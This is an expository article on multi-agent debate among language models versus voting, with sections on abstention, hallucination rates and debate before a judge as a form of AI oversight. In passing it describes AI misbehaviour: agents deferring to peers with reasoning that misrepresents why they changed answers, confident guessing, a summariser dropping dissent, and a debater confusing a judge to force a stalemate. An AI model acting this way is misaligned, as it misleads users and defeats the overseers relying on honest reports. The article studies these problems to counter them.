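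The same experiment included an idealised rule under which an agent keeps the right answer once it has given it, which requires the answer key. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9 per cent, well above the vote. Some of that gain is luck, since an agent that keeps guessing will sometimes hit on the right option. Still, the result suggests that agents in ordinary debates abandon many right answers. Two rules that do not need the answer key, one of which was to adopt the previous round's majority answer 30 per cent of the time, improved on ordinary debate but averaged less than the vote.

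Both of these are small models from 2024. Choi and colleagues tested a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, on two benchmarks, and it scored nearly the same by vote as after two rounds of debate. The scores were 94.3 per cent by vote and 94.0 after debate on school mathematics, and 86.7 and 86.3 on choosing the most likely continuation of a passage.

#### A second try without any discussion

A debate also gives each agent another chance to answer, which may help even if the agent learns nothing from the others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the effect of answering again from the effect of seeing other agents' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again, once without seeing the other answers and once after reading them with their reasoning. The copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when asked to reconsider alone.

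A vote on the models' first answers was right 76.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 77.35 per cent when each model reconsidered alone, and to the same figure after a full debate, which used 57 per cent more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected 107 of the group's answers and made another 107 wrong.

Reading the others' responses did help individual agents somewhat. On the disputed questions, their accuracy was 42.2 per cent when they reconsidered alone and 45.9 per cent after a full debate. But an agent can learn much of this from seeing which answer is most popular among its peers, and the vote already uses that information.

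In a further experiment, agents received four peer answers, a chosen number of which were right. Their accuracy was 5.6 per cent when none of the four was right, 14.0 per cent with one right answer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. Accuracy with an even split was somewhat above half, so the agents may have had some ability to recognise the right answer. But they seldom adopted it when only one peer gave it, which is the case where a debate would add most to a vote.

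#### Newer models

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with solitary reconsideration in three small open models. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. As debates went on, three agents came to count as little more than one independent opinion. Apart from the small gain in accuracy, this is roughly what the counting model predicts.

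The researchers also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, making them answer at once, after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning of their own. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65 per cent of the changes that followed a debate were already in place at this point, compared with 22 per cent of the changes an agent made when reconsidering alone. The reasoning that such an agent then writes is therefore a poor guide to why it changed its answer. This doesn't prove that the agent merely deferred to its peers. It may have recognised a mistake as soon as it was pointed out, as people sometimes do, and the reasoning in a peer's message generally influenced these models more than the answer alone.

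Current leading models may be much less likely to change their answers in debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, set up debates on 50 political and social questions among three GPT-5.6 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. In turns with an instruction to seek common ground, agents reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 per cent when the instruction was to stress-test each position. Yet whatever the instruction, agents ended with their first choice in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

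Some of these agents kept their answer but agreed less strongly with their own argument for it. After a peer objected, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's most likely rating rarely changed. These were opinion questions with no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their answers. The results do show that the warmth or heat of a transcript is a poor guide to whether anyone has changed position.

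### Conditions under which debate beats a vote

There is also a theoretical argument in favour of debate. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, assume that each answer reflects some underlying interpretation of the question. An agent that reads the others' answers works out how likely those answers would be under each interpretation, and updates by Bayes' theorem. They prove that debate is then more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers, given these conditions:

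- The right interpretation makes a right answer more likely than any other interpretation does.
- The wording of the question fits the right interpretation best.
- No agent rules out any interpretation at the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' answers are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first answers fits the right interpretation better than any other.

The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because one good answer may not be enough to change the outcome of a particular debate. Suppose two interpretations are equally plausible, and each answer is three times as likely under the interpretation it fits as under the other. If one answer fits the right interpretation and four fit the wrong one, the odds on the right one are 3 to 81, a probability of less than 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent would side with the majority. If the lone answer contained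 a proof that was 1,000 times as likely under the right interpretation, the odds would be 1,000 to 81, a probability of about 93 per cent. So a minority answer can win a debate if the case for it is much stronger than the case for its rivals, and if the agents can recognise that.

Independence is the hardest condition to accept, because models often share errors and, after the first round, each has read what the others wrote. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE (2025)*, which uses a similar formula, notes that correlated answers can entrench a shared misconception, just as diverse answers can strengthen a correct idea.

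In experiments by Hu and colleagues, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds as they judged other models' replies, checked facts or solved reasoning problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate with debate than with a vote on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain was from 77.8 to 81.8 per cent, but most gains were smaller than the margin of error. On a set of reasoning problems, debate reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.6 to 72.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 81.8 to 74.0 per cent. On another benchmark, when the copies began with a spread of opinions, usually all seven were right or all seven were wrong by the second round.

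Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that these two theories are compatible. Exchanging answers neither helps nor hurts when right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, and it helps when right answers are more persuasive. Researchers have tried several ways to make right answers more persuasive.

### Giving right answers more pull

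#### Training models to criticise

An agent in the counting model takes each answer at face value. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step in which it also examines the arguments and gives extra counts to the answers that survive. Let *d* be the number of these extra counts that go to the right answer, over and above the share *p* that it would have received anyway. Let *S* be the agent's old counts and *C* all the counts it adds in the round. Then:

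expected new credence = *p* + *d* / (*S* + *C*)

The agent with three right counts and two wrong ones reads five answers, of which three are right on average, and has two extra counts to assign. If its criticism were no better than its existing opinion, it would put 1.2 of them on the right answer. If it puts 1.6 there instead, *d* is 0.4 and its expected credence rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4/12, or about 0.63. In the next round the same skill adds only 0.4/19, or about 0.02, because the agent has more old counts to outweigh. Meanwhile the agents grow more alike, which makes their vote less useful. This may be why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

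To make *d* larger, Liu and colleagues have a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem. They then show it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and ask it to answer again. The training rewards right answers at both stages. After this training, five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks by vote and 61.6 per cent after one round of debate. With ordinary training, they averaged 54.2 per cent by vote and 53.6 per cent after debate.

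The trained model does seem to benefit from debate. But five agents answering twice produce ten answers, so a vote among ten would be a fairer comparison than a vote among five. The same model averaged 65.0 per cent with votes among 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and four answers on the other. More votes may therefore be a better use of computing than more discussion, even for a model trained to discuss.

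#### Confidence that tracks correctness

Agents can also attach a confidence to each answer and give more weight to the confident ones. Suppose three of the five answers are right, and agents weight right answers by 0.8 on average and wrong ones by 0.5. An agent that starts with three counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones then adds 2.4 to the right count and 1 to the wrong count. The right answer's share of the total rises from 0.6 to (3 + 2.4) / (5 + 3.4), or about 0.64.

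This works only if agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. With the average stated confidences given earlier, 99.5 per cent for right answers and 97.2 per cent for wrong ones, the agent would move only from 0.6 to 0.603. If agents were more confident when they were wrong, the exchange would make them worse.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use each other's scores. They prove that if confidence is higher on average for right answers, the agents' expected credence in the right answer rises from round to round. On a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2 per cent with this method, compared with 29.0 per cent by vote and 31.6 per cent in an ordinary debate. On MMLU, a much broader test of knowledge, the gain over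 a vote was only about one percentage point.

#### Starting with different answers

A debate can spread a right answer only if at least one agent starts with it or finds it during the debate. Of the GPT-4o agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, about half had no peer with the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues deal with this by drawing ten answers from the model and starting the debate with the five that differ most. At least one of the five was right 91 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 79 per cent with five random answers. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure rose from 74 to 90 per cent. When Qwen's debates also used the confidence training, their accuracy on formal logic was 62 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a vote.

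Choosing for variety discards information about which answer was most common. Suppose six of ten answers are right and the other four are spread over three wrong answers. The most varied set of five must include all four different answers, so the right one gets at most two of the five places. The agents then have to recognise it on its merits. In line with this, variety alone lowered Qwen's score on the full MMLU test from 76.4 per cent by vote to 74.3 per cent, though it helped on most of the other tests.

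Using different models also adds variety, which a vote can use directly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents (2026)* reports that pooling different small models and voting, without debate, made weak systems 10 to 20 points more accurate than their best member. With the same computing budget, debate was no more accurate than sampling several answers and voting, and it took longer.

#### Debating only when in doubt

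Unlike the methods so far, which change how agents debate, Yoa and colleagues' method changes when they debate. A leader agent answers first, and the system checks the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If they are high, the system stops. If not, another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, it consults a third agent, and after that it can turn to one designated as an expert.

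These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three, two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Selective consultation | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote among five runs of selective consultation | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The lead over the vote is only four problems in 500, so the saving in tokens is the more convincing result. But ordinary debate beat the vote on a harder set of problems, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4 per cent with debate, 84.7 per cent with a vote and 86.6 per cent with selective consultation.

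It makes sense for a model to consult others only when it is in doubt because, under the break-even rule, the more accurate a model already is, the more selective it must be about reversing its answers. Across the two models, answers with very high token probabilities were right 85.5 per cent of the time. Revising them would raise accuracy only if the model were about six times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Answers with low probabilities were right 50.9 per cent of the time, so almost any ability to tell good advice from bad would be enough for revision to raise accuracy.

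If the leader consults other models when it is in doubt, its expected accuracy rises by at least the product of three numbers: how often it is in doubt, how often a consulted model then makes a useful suggestion, and how much a useful suggestion raises the leader's chance of being right. If these are 30 per cent, 50 per cent and 40 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6 points. This assumes that a consultation without a useful suggestion does no harm, which would be false for a leader that gives in easily.

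### Exchanges that add evidence

A vote counts each model's first answer once, as a piece of evidence. If other models then merely repeat that answer, they add no evidence. Suppose five models, each right 60 per cent of the time, answer a yes/no question independently, and three say yes. The odds for yes are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If the models then debate and the two dissenters join the majority without hearing a new argument, the probability is still 60 per cent. Someone who saw only the final answers and took them for five independent opinions would calculate odds of 1.5 to the fifth power, or 88 per cent. A developer who uses debate should therefore keep the first answers and show them alongside the final one.

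An argument can add evidence if the model that receives it can check it. When one model points out that another has misread a date or dropped a minus sign, the second can recheck the text or the calculation. One such correction can justify overturning a majority of any size. Checking is easier when the argument includes a program the model can run, a proof a computer can verify or a passage the model can look up. Without some check, a fluent argument for a wrong answer may be as persuasive as a sound argument for the right one.

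Debate has its clearest advantage when the agents have seen different evidence. The benchmarks above seldom test this because they give every agent the same question. If five agents each read a different part of a company's accounts, and no single part showed anything wrong, all five would vote that the accounts were sound. But if one mentioned a loan to a subsidiary, and another mentioned that the subsidiary had closed the year before, any of them could see the problem. They would have to share these findings, because exchanging only verdicts would leave them in the same position as Nora and Omar when they both kept saying 1/2.

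## When a group of models should give no answer

Models may still give different answers after sharing all their information. The system that combines their answers must then pick one or abstain, either by giving no answer or by passing the question on.

Abstaining is the act that corresponds to suspending judgement, which is a state of mind. Either can occur without the other, as with the doctor who had to choose a treatment. In a quiz that doesn't penalise mistakes, a system should answer even if its credence in its best answer is only 0.2. A group can also abstain when none of its members does. If one model answers $43 and another answers $45, the system that combines their answers may give none, even though neither model is undecided.

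### How sure a system should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and silence earns nothing. If a system's credence in its best answer is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This beats silence only if:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The bar is 0 when mistakes cost nothing, 0.5 when *c* is 1, and 0.95 when *c* is 19.

When two equally reliable models give opposite answers to a yes/no question, each answer deserves a credence of 0.5. If *c* is 3, the bar is 0.75, and answering would lose a point on average, so the system should give no answer. If *c* is 0.5, the bar is a third, so the system should answer on the same evidence. Either answer would gain a quarter of a point on average.

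The rule is easier to combine with peers' opinions when stated as odds. The system should answer only if the odds of being right are greater than *c* to 1. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident (odds of 9 to 1), and a peer that is right 80 per cent of the time (4 to 1) disagrees for independent reasons. The odds fall to 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1. If *c* is 3, the system should now abstain, although it still has good reason to think its answer is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong.

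*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of declining to answer back to Chow (1970), who derived the best rules for balancing mistakes against the penalty for declining. Declining often does harm, as when a patient waits for treatment. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining loses *s* points, the confidence needed to answer is (*c* − *s*) / (1 + *c*). With *c* at 3 and *s* at 1, the threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.75 when declining has no penalty.

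Many tests of language models implicitly set *c* to zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that giving mistakes and abstentions the same score encourages guessing, because a guess has some chance of being right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adds that accuracy on the answered questions alone has the opposite fault, because it ignores how many questions the system skipped. A system could score 100 per cent by answering one easy question in a hundred. Researchers therefore report both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

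### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a false answer when they should have admitted that they didn't know. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all.

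The rates differ enormously. The lowest belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent. In November it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

These figures don't mean that half of what Claude Opus 5.5 says is false. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it sets *c* at 1. From a model's net score and its hallucination rate, we can work out the rest:

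| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Partial answer or none | 17% | 37% |
| Points per 100 questions if *c* = 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| Points per 100 questions if *c* = 1 | 48 | 54 |
| Points per 100 questions if *c* = 3 | 13 | 45 |

Opus gets more questions right than Carbon, but the two are about equally useful to someone who can easily spot and discard a mistake. Carbon is far better when mistakes have serious consequences.

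A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing too readily, though. A perfectly calibrated model might have a credence of 0.6 in its answer to every question. If *c* is 1, it should answer them all, and it would get 60 per cent right. Its hallucination rate would still be 100 per cent, because the rate leaves out correct answers and the model never declined to answer.

### Disagreement as a warning

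A system needs a way to tell which answers to withhold. One common method is to ask the same model several times and abstain when its answers vary, but this misses mistakes the model repeats every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers that small models gave most consistently. Even among these, the wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

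They then compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so that both methods needed the same number of answers. After the system had withheld the 20 per cent of answers that looked least certain, accuracy on the rest was as follows:

| Benchmark | One model asked ten times | Five models asked twice each |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 66.2% | 69.2% |
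| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gains and the two losses are small, and they come from models released in 2024. The method works best on questions with one right answer that models phrase similarly. It works badly for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article may differ a lot, which is no reason to doubt either.

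Stronger models gave larger gains. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the most common answer was right 95.6 per cent of the time. When the panel answered only if at least three models agreed, 98.5 per cent of its answers were right and it left 6 per cent of the problems unanswered. Requiring all four to agree raised accuracy to 99.5 per cent and left 15 per cent unanswered.

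Which of these rules is best depends on *c*. The last three columns give the panel's total points on the 500 problems.

| The panel answers | Right | Wrong | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 478 | 22 | 467 | 412 | 38 |
| If three or four agree | 463 | 7 | 460 | 442 | 323 |
| Only if all four agree | 423 | 2 | 422 | 417 | 383 |

The figure to compare with the bar is how often the panel is right at each level of agreement, because average accuracy can easily lead to the wrong choice. If *c* is 20, the bar is about 0.95. The rule that accepts three votes is above it, with an average accuracy of 98.5 per cent, but most of the answers it accepts were unanimous. On the 45 or so problems where exactly three models agreed, the majority was right only about 89 per cent of the time, so the panel should have given no answer. On the remaining 30, the most common answer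 was right about half the time.

#### Other signals

A model's own probabilities can be a better signal than agreement for deciding which queries to answer. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) covers 7,749 queries on which a system often picks the wrong one of several possible objects. Answering only when there was full agreement raised accuracy from 37.7 to 64.7 per cent, but left 82 per cent of the queries unanswered. Using the model's own probabilities to choose the same number of queries gave an accuracy of 70.6 per cent.

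A system can also measure the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), this was a better guide to when to abstain than the first model's uncertainty about its own words. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost all the answers were right when the system kept only the 20 per cent to which the second model assigned the highest probability. That leaves four questions in five unanswered, which is a serious drawback but may be acceptable where a person can deal with them.

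A system that rarely answers can also seem better at detecting missing evidence than it is. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a rule that withholds answers based on how much variants of one model (an ensemble) disagree. To see whether the rule detected missing evidence, the researchers replaced the passage that a question depended on. On CoQA, the system still answered 3.6 to 7.6 per cent of the altered prompts. On TriviaQA, it answered almost none of them, but it also answered almost none of the unaltered ones.

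### When every model makes the same mistake

No rule based on disagreement can catch an error that all the models share. *LLMs as a Jury* calls the frequency of such errors the shared-error floor. In the simplest version, one wrong answer is especially tempting, and a model that goes wrong gives that answer with probability *s*. For a panel of *M* models:

floor = (chance that all *M* are wrong) × *s*^*M*

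Suppose four models are each right 80 per cent of the time, and *s* is 0.8. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.16 per cent of questions and will give the same wrong answer on about 0.07 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives about 2.9 per cent for the same wrong answer, more than forty times as many.

The floor was 0.4 per cent on the mathematics problems, 3 per cent on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and 14.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro (a broad test with ten options per question). Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from habits all four models had learned. For example, they all reported a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use, even though the question required a different one.

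At these rates, a panel that answers only when it is unanimous gains little and may lose points. On GPQA, the reported figures imply that the panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and right on 20 of them. If *c* is 3, answering those 26 would earn 2 points. On MMLU-Pro, the panel was unanimous on about 480 of 1,000 questions and right on 337. Answering them would lose 92 points, so the panel should give no answer even when all four models agree. The panel's overall scores on these two tests, 37 and 46 per cent by majority vote, are low for models of this strength, and a better setup might raise them.

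Adding similar models would help little, because they may make the same mistake. Checking the answer against something outside the panel can expose a shared mistake. This could be a calculation, a source document or a record of how often unanimous answers on this kind of question have been right.

### What to do with an unresolved split

Silence is only one response to a split, and often not the best. Take two models that each get 90 per cent of questions right. They err independently, there are ten possible answers to each question, and their mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. If they disagree, each answer deserves a credence of about 0.48, as the diners' answers did. If *c* is 3, the system's options compare like this:

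| Response | Average points |
|---|---|
| Give one of the two answers | −1.09 |
| Say nothing | 0 |
| Ask a third independent model, and answer only if it agrees with either | 0.82, less the cost of asking |
| Pass the question to a person who gets 95% of such questions right | 0.80, less the cost of their time |
| Show both answers to a user who can pick out the right one 90% of the time when it is there | 0.43 |

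The third model does so well because it gives the same answer as one of the first two in 87 per cent of cases, and that answer is right nearly 99 per cent of the time. This depends entirely on the third model being independent of the other two.

Developers can save money by consulting more models only when the first ones disagree. With the panel in *LLMs as a Jury*, asking two models first and the other two only after a split matched the full panel's accuracy on the mathematics problems, with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. But if the first two models agree on a wrong answer, the system stops there. Yoa and colleagues' selective consultation also uses other models only when the leading model is uncertain, but it always gives an answer, even if the leading model is still uncertain afterwards. A developer could add the threshold rule as a last step.

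A check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion is better still. Computer programs suit this well, because a system can run two of them on the same inputs and compare the results. When the panel's programs all behaved identically, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent when they didn't. Differences between programs also show the developer where to look. If two programs give different results for an empty list, the developer can work out which result is correct, if either is, and this is usually much easier than judging the whole program.

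Passing the hard cases to a person will make the remaining decisions look better even if the system judges no better than before. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) compares three ways of deciding when an automated job interview has produced enough evidence for a recommendation. The most selective method made a decision on 71 per cent of responses, with a disagreement rate of 1.95 per cent, and the least selective decided on 93 per cent, with a rate of 4.5 per cent. The paper warns that each method kept a different set of responses, so the lower rate may only mean that the difficult ones had been removed. The outcome for applicants also depends on what happens to the other 29 per cent of responses, because the system's caution does not help if a tired recruiter simply rejects those applicants.

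#### Showing the split to the user

Showing both answers leaves the decision to the user, which makes sense only if the user can judge between them. In the example above, showing both is better than giving no answer if the user can pick out the right answer at least 79 per cent of the time when it is one of the two. A programmer who can run both pieces of code will do that easily. A patient looking at two diagnoses probably won't, and would be better served by a recommendation to see a doctor and the reason for it.

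Users also differ in how much they have at stake, and the system seldom knows how much that is. Someone choosing a film and someone choosing a medicine may type similar questions. If the display includes a usable confidence level, each user can decide whether it is high enough for them.

Readers can't use a count such as "four of five models agree" as a confidence level, because the votes may not be independent. It would be more honest to report how often the majority has been right when these models have split four to one on similar questions, for example 70 per cent of the time. Readers then don't need to know how independent the models are, because that figure already includes the effect of their shared mistakes.

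The dissenting answer should come with a reason that the user can check, such as the line in a contract that the other models overlooked. If a "council" of models has one member write up the result, that member may leave out the dissent or merge the answers into a compromise that no model proposed, like $44 for the restaurant bill. Showing the original answers alongside the summary lets users catch this.

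### Debate before a judge

In the other procedure called debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Each model tries to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge has to be able to follow the argument but not to answer the question. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as the three researchers hoped it would be.

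Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Models that had read a story debated a question about it in front of judges who hadn't read it. Model judges were right 48 per cent of the time without help and 76 per cent after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60 and 88 per cent. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, but many real disputes have no evidence that is so easy to check.

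Often neither debater concedes. A debater rewarded for winning has no reason to concede, so the judge can't learn which answer is right from its persistence. In the restaurant case, by contrast, the friend would presumably admit a mistake if she found one, so her standing by $45 after a second look is some evidence that it's correct.

The judge should attend instead to what each side managed to produce. Suppose that a debater with the right answer finds a decisive piece of checkable evidence in 60 per cent of debates, and that a debater with the wrong answer finds something that looks as good in 20 per cent. The judge starts with no opinion. If only the first debater produces such evidence, the likelihood ratio in its favour is:

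(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.4) = 6

The judge should then be 86 per cent confident in the first debater's answer, which is above the threshold of 0.75. If both debaters produce such evidence, or neither does, the ratio is 1, and the judge should return to the credence they had before the debate. A judge who began at 0.5 should give no verdict if *c* is 3. A judge who began at 0.8 on independent grounds may still rule for the side those grounds favour.

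If a judge is allowed to give no verdict, a debater may try to confuse the judge instead of persuading them. For example, two models might debate whether a piece of software is safe to install, under a rule that nobody installs it without a verdict. The model arguing that it is unsafe needs only a stalemate, which it can get by raising more objections than the judge has time to check. If the default were to install the software, the model arguing that it is safe would have the same advantage. The judge can limit this tactic by requiring each side to rest its case on one claim that somebody can check, and by counting a refusal to name one against the side that refuses.
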